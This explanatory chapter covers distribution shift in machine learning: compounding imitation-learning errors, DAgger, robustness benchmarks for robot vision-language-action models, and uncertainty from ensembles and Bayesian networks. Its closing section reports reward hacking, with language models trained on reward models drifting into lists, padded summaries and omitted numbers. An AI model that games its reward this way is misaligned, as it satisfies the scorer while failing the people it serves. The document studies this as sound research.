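A robot can cause its own distribution shift, even if nothing around it changes, because its outputs are movements, which partly determine what its camera records next. If a car steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the road from an angle that is rare in the training data. The model is more likely to err on that image, and another error can take the car even further from familiar views. This could not happen in the experiments described so far, because a model's prediction had no effect on its next input.

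A *policy* is a program that chooses a robot's actions. *Imitation learning* trains a policy on demonstrations by an expert, often a person. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each moment of a demonstration as an ordinary training example, with the camera image as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game this way. Its error on held-out images was close to its error on the training images, yet it left the track three or four times per lap, and more demonstrations did not help.

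### Errors that grow with the square of the task length

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the task length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always chooses the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be its average over all steps.

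1. Until its first error, the policy acts exactly like the expert and reaches the same states. The chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. After that error, the policy may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task. At worst, it loses that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps.
3. Multiplying the chance by the loss and adding up the steps gives a bound on the extra cost. With $J$ for the expected total cost of the policy $\hat\pi$ or the expert $\pi^*$,

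$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

For example, suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If every error stayed isolated, it would lose one step on average. If it never recovers from its first error, step $t$ goes well only if the first $t$ actions were all correct, so the average loss is

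$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \approx 37 \text{ steps}.$$

| Steps in the task | Chance of error per step | Steps lost if errors stay isolated | Steps lost without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss at the lower error rate but only triples it at the higher rate, because most attempts have already failed by then and a policy cannot lose more steps than the task has.

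### When errors compound less, or more

The worked example assumes that errors are spread evenly over all attempts. If the policy were instead wrong at every step in 1% of attempts and perfect in the rest, its average error would still be 1%, but it would lose only one step per attempt on average. Evenly spread errors cause it to lose more steps, but they are easier to notice in training because 63% of 100-step demonstrations would contain at least one.

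This helps to explain a more optimistic result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning low probability to the expert's action. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they prove that the expected loss is at most of the order

$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

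which is linear in the task length. The proof assumes that the expert is deterministic, that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and that the same policy is used at every step. It does not contradict the quadratic bound, which describes the worst case for a given average error. Foster and colleagues show that training can avoid that worst case under these assumptions.

The assumption of an exact match often fails for robots, because their actions are continuous. A policy might steer at 10.1 degrees when the expert steers at 10, and make small errors like this at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

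The result holds even for systems in which disturbances would die out if the robot did nothing. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible physical systems, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in, and the actions that stabilise one destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate the expert.

The theorem covers specially constructed tasks and smooth policies that choose each action from the current state, either without randomness or with the same random noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a task and found that errors grew less with *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before using another observation. They also proved that plain behaviour cloning works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

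### Collecting corrections with DAgger

A more direct remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the policy actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for this called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
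2. The policy controls the robot. For each state it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken, which the developer records but the robot does not carry out.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take control part of the time in early rounds, when a bad policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

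The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ *in the states it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$. If a wrong action never adds more than five steps, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most five steps. If a wrong action can drive the robot off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

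DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate in the states it visits only if some available policy can imitate the expert well on the accumulated data. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Bagnell notes that formal results cover methods such as linear predictors and Gaussian processes, although DAgger often works in practice with other methods.

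Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's data included the positions where Mario was stuck, and later policies learned to get out of them.

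These corrections are hard to obtain. Each round of the racing game required about 1,000 steering labels from a person, or 15,000 over 15 rounds. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, but they came from a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and few real tasks have such an expert. The policy also has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them. The racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real vehicle might be wrecked. Foster and colleagues note that access to an expert during training can be costly or infeasible, which is why most imitation learning still uses fixed demonstrations.

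Corrections also cannot supply information that is missing from the input. Bagnell reports that a drone trained with DAgger flew through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. But it sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding another.

### Narrow data, linked errors and the need to act

Robots also encounter shifts they did not cause. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) points out that pots, pans and clothes differ between households and countries, so every home is a new environment for a household robot. Demonstrations from one laboratory cannot cover this variety.

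A new camera position alone can make a policy fail. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a simulated robot arm trained with one camera position succeeded in 91.1% of attempts with the camera in that position and in 16.8% with it elsewhere. Training on the same scenes rendered from different viewpoints raised the success rate with the camera elsewhere to 79.8%, which suggests that most of the loss came from views missing from the original training data.

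The way developers collect data can also differ from the way they later use the robot. In another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a delivery drone flies slowly and cautiously while it gathers data on how others react to it. If it later uses the resulting model to fly aggressively, others may react in ways that don't appear in the data.

Besides reducing the effective size of a training set, correlated frames can lead a detector to make many errors in a row in deployment. A car's training data may mix images from many kinds of weather, but a single trip often has only one. If a detector misses a tree in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the tree in five given consecutive frames is 1 in 100,000. If it misses trees mainly in fog, it could miss the same tree in every frame of a foggy trip. The risk of a collision is much higher in the second case, even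 though the average error rate is the same.

A robot also cannot abstain as easily as a classifier. Sinha and colleagues stress that it must always choose some action, even when it detects an unfamiliar input. A drone with an unreliable camera could land, but landing on a busy road might be worse than flying on. Abstention is therefore useful only with a safe fallback, which developers must also design and test.

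Success rates can miss some of the physical damage an error may cause. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo et al., 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that dropped a bowl after the camera angle changed, then picked it up and put it on a plate. The benchmark counted this as a success, although a real bowl might have broken. The paper also reports cases in which two policies had similar success rates under the same change, but the change affected the robot's movement very differently with each policy. Jerky movement can put mechanical stress on the robot and wear it out.

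### Which unfamiliar inputs matter?

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot, not just on one model's accuracy. Suppose the delivery drone's detector has never encountered a certain species of bird. Missing such a bird far away is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree could. A measure of unfamiliarity might still rank the bird as the more unusual input.

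On this view, an unfamiliar input matters only if it changes whether the robot succeeds safely. The same prediction error can be harmless at low speed and disastrous at high speed. Other parts of the system can also compensate for the error, for instance by using a different sensor.

No one can tell that an error is harmless without knowing how it affects later decisions. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because developers cannot list every condition that affects a robot's learned parts. They therefore recommend monitoring robots during operation, which a later section covers.

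A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why detecting an object is not enough to avoid hitting it. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. The system kept changing its classification of her, and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go.

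The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The report shows that the system's design omitted a situation that occurs on ordinary roads, but not that a neural network was overconfident or that its training data lacked such pedestrians.

### Robots that reach for where an object used to be

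The best evidence on how current robot policies handle small changes comes from simulation. Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm carries out tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 starting states per task. The test tasks match the training tasks except for tiny changes in where the objects start.

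*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, after changing the appearance and position of objects, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. It reports that existing models score above 90% on the standard benchmark, though OpenVLA's average is lower in other tests, at about 77%. When the objects' positions changed, performance nearly collapsed. On the suite where tasks differ mainly in their goals, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts.

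The robots seem to have partly memorised the movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot moved in almost the same way.

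These robot failures resemble the confident errors in earlier sections, but Zhou and colleagues measured success, not confidence, so their results do not show whether an uncertainty estimate would have given a warning.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested a wider range of changes, using 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks that varied the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but in only 15.8% with a different camera view and 6.6% with a different starting pose. With new backgrounds, it still succeeded in 78.5%.

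A second camera on the robot's wrist made some models more robust. After changes to the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. But the wrist camera could not correct a model's failure to follow instructions. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to almost zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

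### Higher scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus than OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models in the original tests, which scored 69.6%. Higham and colleagues cite overall scores of 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5, and *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a model that receives a structured demonstration along with its instruction.

These results are compatible with LIBERO-PRO's because the benchmarks change different things. LIBERO-Plus averages over seven kinds of change, one of which, layout, includes both adding distracting objects and moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with distracting objects but did much worse when the target moved. In *StellaVLA*, the demonstration improved the average score by 10.1 points over a baseline model, but the score under layout changes by only 0.1 points.

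An average success rate can hide very different strengths, as it does for the two models below. *Leap-VLA* (2026) tested a policy trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) tested one that also predicts how the scene will change. The table gives their success rates on LIBERO-Plus in per cent.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Leap-VLA | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants | 69.6 | 69.2 | 87.8 |
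| Camera view | 59.7 | 77.2 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 68.4 | 96.2 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 53.5 | 86.8 |
| Background | 92.4 | 55.6 | 94.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT and Leap-VLA have almost the same average score, but OpenVLA-OFT is the better choice if the lighting is likely to change, and Leap-VLA if the camera is likely to move. ΔWAM has the highest average, yet it scored only 58.4% when the layout changed. The model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) followed the older pattern, scoring 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus. It scored about 94% or more under new lighting and backgrounds but only 61% from new starting poses.

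The size of the change matters too. Leap-VLA's score fell from 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 53.3% at the hardest. As researchers start to design models around a robustness test, scores on that test become weaker evidence of how the models handle other changes. According to Higham and colleagues, VLANeXt's developers chose its design partly by trying many combinations and keeping what worked best on LIBERO-Plus.

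### What do the scores measure?

High scores on the original LIBERO benchmark are weak evidence of general skill. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 90 million parameters that could not read instructions and looked up each task by its number. It scored between 98.8% and 100% on three suites, within one percentage point of the best published results, and 92.4% on the fourth. A model with general skill would also score well, so the result shows only that a high score cannot distinguish such a model from one that looks up tasks by number.

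Jiang and colleagues also question what LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus establish. Both benchmarks use situations outside the training distribution, so a drop in performance could reflect weak generalisation instead of overfitting to the test. To separate these explanations, Jiang and colleagues made changes that stayed within the training distribution. On LIBERO, drawing new starting states from the usual range changed success by less than one point. On another benchmark, CALVIN, the training data had blocks in many positions but the official test used fixed ones. A model called X-VLA completed an average of 4.17 out of five tasks on the official test, but only 3.14 when the blocks were in other positions from the training range. A policy can therefore depend on the details of a test even when its training data were more varied.

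*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much the scores depend on the test conditions. In six of the ten tasks in one LIBERO suite, the target object is in the same place in all 50 starting states, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 centimetres. The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres. Since a robot might be unable to reach some of the new positions, they kept only those where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time.

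X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in about 98% of the standard tests. With the object in its new positions, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1%, but π0.5's fell only to 89.5%, which is another example of underspecification. The near-collapse in LIBERO-PRO therefore does not occur in every model or test condition, although choosing positions that another model could handle may have made this test easier.

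Fine-tuning can make a policy more dependent on familiar positions without lowering its score on standard tests. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on individual tasks. On one task, it still succeeded in every standard test, but its success rate in the new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Fine-tuning on LIBERO's own human demonstrations had a smaller effect, an average loss of 6.6 points.

LIBERO-Plus also had faulty instructions. In 8,493 of its 10,030 variants, the software had added settings to the instruction, so a request to put soup in a basket might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the success of two small models, SmolVLA and a version of it fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, by 18 to 52 points, depending on the suite. Success changed by at most 8.2 points for the other eight models. On one suite, π0 led the fine-tuned SmolVLA by 36.5 points with the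 faulty instructions but trailed it by 12.4 with the corrected ones.

The fault probably doesn't explain most of the failures that Fei and colleagues found, since π0 and OpenVLA-OFT were among the eight models that changed little. But it means a low score on a changed camera view can partly reflect the extra text. The two SmolVLA models did respond to language, since they carried out a different task when the instruction asked for it, but adding two irrelevant words to a normal instruction greatly reduced their success.

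Scores also depend on how many actions a robot carries out before it uses a new camera image. π0.5's default in these tests was 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds of simulated time. Reducing this to ten raised its success rate from 85.7% to 98.2% in the standard positions and from 40.2% to 89.5% in the new positions. But on LIBERO's longest tasks, X-VLA's success rate fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when it used a new image every five actions instead of every 30.

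## Do ensembles and Bayesian neural networks give better uncertainty under shift?

The robot models X-VLA and π0.5 did equally well on standard tests but very differently once the target object moved. Developers use ensembles and Bayesian neural networks to try to turn such differences into a warning. Both methods collect predictions from many networks that fit the training data about equally well. If those predictions disagree on a new input, the training data probably don't determine the answer for that input.

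### Three ways to get many predictions

A deep ensemble often has three to ten networks, trained identically except for the random seed. Each network outputs a probability for every class, and the ensemble's prediction for each class is the average of these probabilities across the networks.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but for this method they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and average the outputs.

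A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights $w$ instead of a single value for each. The developer chooses a prior $p(w)$, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data:

$$p(w\mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The prediction is an average over this posterior. In practice, the developer draws $S$ sets of weights from it and averages their predictions:

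$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,w_s).$$

The exact posterior of a neural network is infeasible to compute, so every practical method approximates it. Many researchers regard deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as rough approximations too.

| Method | What varies between predictions | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Random seed | One per member |
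| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | One |
| Bayesian neural network | Weights drawn from the posterior | Depends on the approximation |

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different parts of a dataset. Some pairs ended up in the same *basin*, where every network on a straight line between the two sets of weights also had a low error. These pairs made the same mistakes more often than pairs that ended up in different basins. Networks trained from different seeds were more diverse, but each one requires a full training run.

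### Doubt within networks and disagreement between them

The entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ splits into two parts. With $M$ networks that predict $p_1,\dots,p_M$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{doubt within networks}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement between them}}.$$

The disagreement term is zero only when all the networks make the same prediction. Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that a dark shape is a pedestrian. The table gives the entropies in bits.

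| Predictions | Average | Total | Doubt within | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When two networks predict 0.9 and 0.1, each is fairly confident, but their average is 0.5. Two predictions of 0.5 give the same average and the same total entropy without any disagreement. The split therefore distinguishes these two cases, which the average prediction alone can't do.

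Researchers often interpret the uncertainty in each network's prediction as aleatoric and the disagreement between networks as epistemic. This is reasonable only if the networks' predictions cover the plausible answers, because an error that all the networks share does not increase their disagreement.

### When an accurate Bayesian calculation does harm

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a close approximation to the Bayesian average can do much worse under shift than ordinary training. This is unexpected if ensembles are a rough approximation to the same average, since a better approximation should arguably do better. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate method that took several hours on eight graphics processors even for small networks. The ordinary training used weight decay and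 looked for the single most probable set of weights, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) solution.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. But on the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

The cause is easiest to explain with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which many pixels near the border are black in every image:

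1. A black pixel has the value zero, and the network multiplies it by a weight. The product is zero whatever the weight, so the weight has no effect on any training prediction.
2. The data therefore contain no information about this weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network has a random value there.
3. In ordinary training, weight decay pulls the weight to zero because nothing in the data opposes it.
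4. If noise lights up the border in deployment, the Bayesian networks multiply the new pixel values by random weights and pass the result on to later layers. The MAP network ignores those pixels.

The random weights do not cancel out in the average, because a ReLU unit cuts off negative totals at zero. Suppose a hidden unit normally receives a total input of 1, and noise raises 100 border pixels to 0.5. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, these pixels add a random number with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times 0.5^2} = 5$ to the total, and the unit's average output rises from 1 to about 2.5.

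In a linear model, the additions would cancel, so the average prediction would stay the same and only the variance of the predictions would grow, as it did for the wet road. Bayesian linear regression therefore avoids the problem.

Any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data has the same effect. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for instance, the data do not constrain the weight on their difference. Convolutional networks apply the same weights to small patches all over the image, so for them the combination must stay constant in every patch. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images in selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the MAP network. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions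 in which the images varied most.

The damage to Bayesian networks depends on the type of shift. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Bayesian networks did comparatively well on rotated or shifted digits, because these changes are less likely to break the linear relationships. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on another set of photographs, they beat the MAP network but not the deep ensemble.

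Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution. Monte Carlo dropout avoids it too, because it is a modified form of ordinary training. This robustness depends on weight decay, because without it the unused weights would keep their random starting values. The drawback is that if every ensemble member ignores the border, the members will not disagree when its pixels light up. This is fine if the border contains only noise, but if the ignored input mattered, as the wetness of the road does, every member would miss it. The comparisons above measure accuracy, so they do not show which method's confidence was more appropriate.

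#### Priors that reduce the damage

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov for the weights in the first layer:

$$p(w) = \mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance of the weights is $\epsilon$, so the weights stay close to zero. In other directions, the prior variance grows with the variance of the inputs.

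The EmpCov prior made Bayesian networks more robust, especially to noise, and roughly competitive with deep ensembles. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than the MAP network, and a convolutional network trained on MNIST improved substantially only with another prior, which limits the sum of the weights. EmpCov also makes the same assumption as weight decay, that inputs that did not vary in training should have little influence later.

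### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei change the prior so that the model becomes less certain about unfamiliar inputs, which is almost the opposite of suppressing the effect of those inputs.

In an ordinary Bayesian model, a new input leaves the posterior over the weights unchanged, but the predictive uncertainty can still depend on that input. Weights drawn from one fixed posterior can give nearly identical predictions at one input and widely different ones at another, and in linear regression the variance grows with distance from the data. The paper's claim that a new input does not affect the predictive uncertainty in such a model is therefore too strong. Its method adds a distribution over the weights that changes with the input.

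For classification, their *adaptive prior* over the parameters $\theta$, given training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a new input $x^*$, is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*) \;\propto\; \prod_{y}\Big[p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y\mid x_i,\theta)\Big].$$

The product runs over every possible label, so the prior does not use the correct ones. With two classes, if the model gives the new input a probability of $p$ for one class, that input contributes a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$. If two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but one gives 0.5 at the new input and the other gives 0.99, the factor favours the less confident prediction by about 25 to 1.

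At a familiar input, all the weights that fit the data give similar values of $p$, so the factor has little effect. At an unfamiliar input, the factor pulls the average prediction towards 50%. This raises the total entropy but not necessarily the disagreement, because the factor favours weights that all predict about 50%. For numerical outcomes, the formula as Slavutsky and Blei implement it favours predictions near the middle of a chosen range, which does not necessarily widen the error bars.

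#### Synthetic environments

Slavutsky and Blei avoid recalculating the posterior for each input by training a second network that takes the new input and a summary of the training data and outputs a distribution over the weights of the final layer. Training this network requires examples of shifted data, which developers usually lack. The researchers therefore draw many small random samples from the training set, called *synthetic environments*. A small sample often differs from the full dataset by chance, and these differences stand in for future shifts. The training objective also penalises uneven performance across the environments.

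They prove that with enough sampled environments, at least one is likely to resemble the deployment distribution, provided that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in the training data. But the number needed can be enormous. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted, and each environment had 20 images. The chance that 20 training images drawn at random include at least 18 corrupted ones is about 1 in 6 quadrillion. With ten environments at each of 25 training steps, the most shifted one would typically have six or seven corrupted images. The theorem therefore does not explain the results, although training on milder shifts may still have helped.

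#### Results

The clearest evidence about uncertainty comes from a synthetic classification task whose training data lacked the middle range of the input. The new method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. Its accuracy was 90%, the same as the best of the three. In a synthetic regression, it was the only method whose error bars had the right shape.

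On real data, the method had the highest accuracy in six image experiments and the lowest or nearly the lowest error in three regressions. These experiments measured the quality of the predictions but not of the uncertainty estimates. The training sets included some of the shifted cases, usually 10%, and the comparison had no deep ensemble. It is unclear whether the method would give better uncertainty estimates than an ensemble when a condition is completely new.

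### Does disagreement reveal a shift, or an error?

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about disagreement between ensemble members. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, found that this disagreement was a sensitive sign of degraded medical images. They trained networks to mark brain tumours in magnetic resonance scans and compared a single network with an ensemble of three that differed only in random seed. On clean scans from 271 patients, the ensemble was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE about 0.01 lower.

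The difference was larger on the degraded scans. Under the strongest *bias field*, a gradual change in brightness across the scan, the single network's ECE rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement within the ensemble rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance. A 23% rise in variance is a rise of about 11% in standard deviation, which is still twice the rise in the single network's uncertainty. The degradation was also mild and artificial. Under the strongest bias field, the single network's overlap with the correct tumour outlines fell only from 0.900 to 0.882, on a scale from 0 to 1.

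In contrast, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, found that disagreement among ensemble members was a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. Their example was a newsroom that uses an ensemble to detect fake videos and can check only a tenth of the ensemble's decisions. They simulated such ensembles, with 3 to 50 members, and ranked the same decisions by the total entropy of the average prediction and by disagreement alone. In all 40 settings, checking the top tenth by disagreement caught fewer errors than checking the top tenth by total entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

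An example with three members shows how this can happen:

| Predictions | Average | Total entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

If the averages are calibrated, the decision at 0.52 is wrong 48% of the time and the one at 0.89 is wrong 11% of the time. The riskier decision ranks first by total entropy but last by disagreement.

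Larger ensembles did not solve the problem. In the simulations, some cases came from a shifted condition in which the members' individual errors were larger. Adding members makes this condition easier to recognise from their disagreement. But averaging also cancels more of the individual errors, so knowing the condition says less about whether the average is wrong. For a closely related classifier, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that this knowledge can change the probability of an error by at most

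$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2},$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the standard deviations of the individual errors in the ordinary and shifted conditions, $s$ is that of the error all members share, and $M$ is the number of members. With the largest difference they simulated ($\tau_0 = 0.3$, $\tau_1 = 1.8$, $s = 0.5$), the limit is about 6 percentage points for 50 members. For three members it is 97 points, which is hardly a limit at all.

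Both studies can be right because detecting a shift is a different task from finding individual errors. Shet and colleagues tested whether average disagreement rises as scans degrade. It can rise on most scans without being highest where the network is wrong, and they report that disagreement became less useful for locating errors within a scan as degradation increased. The studies also used different baselines. Shet and colleagues compared disagreement with a single network's confidence, whereas Bernardino and Aparicio compared it with the same ensemble's total entropy, which already includes disagreement.

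A hospital could therefore monitor average disagreement to detect a change of scanner, and use total entropy to choose which predictions a doctor should check. The advice about total entropy is less certain because it comes from simulations in which the shared error was equally large in both conditions. If a real shift also increases the members' shared errors, high disagreement would be a better sign of mistakes than it was in the simulations.

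### Ensembles of reward models

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train it on human comparisons between pairs of answers. They then either train the language model to get high scores or use *best-of-n* selection, which means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Both procedures cause a distribution shift, because they favour unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. Exploiting such errors is called *reward hacking*.

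Ensembles are a natural defence, since retrained reward models often disagree. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) describes ten independently trained reward models that gave noticeably different scores to the same harmless answer about Superman. It recommends limiting how far the language model moves in directions where the reward is uncertain.

#### What the ensembles catch

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Their scores agreed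 even less after the researchers trained a language model using one of them as the reward.

The researchers then used ensembles of five to choose the best of many summaries. The table gives the share of chosen summaries that a larger reward model scored higher than those of the original language model.

| Reward used for selection | Preferred summaries |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
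| Ensemble with one pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with five pretraining seeds | 90% |

An ensemble helps when only some members make a mistake. In one case, a single reward model gave a high score to an off-topic answer, and the low scores from the others corrected it. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members shared one, presumably because members with the same pretraining share more errors. Gleave and Irving reported poor results with reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that shared pretraining was the cause. Penalising disagreement, by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, made little difference compared with averaging alone.

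The larger reward model had learned from the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some errors with the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a separate language model as a judge. The judge still rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings revealed more reward hacking as the model being trained moved further from its starting point.

#### What they miss

Even the ensembles with five pretraining seeds did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

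- When the researchers trained a language model to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- When they trained it to write good summaries, the summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled.
- When they trained it to be factually accurate, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

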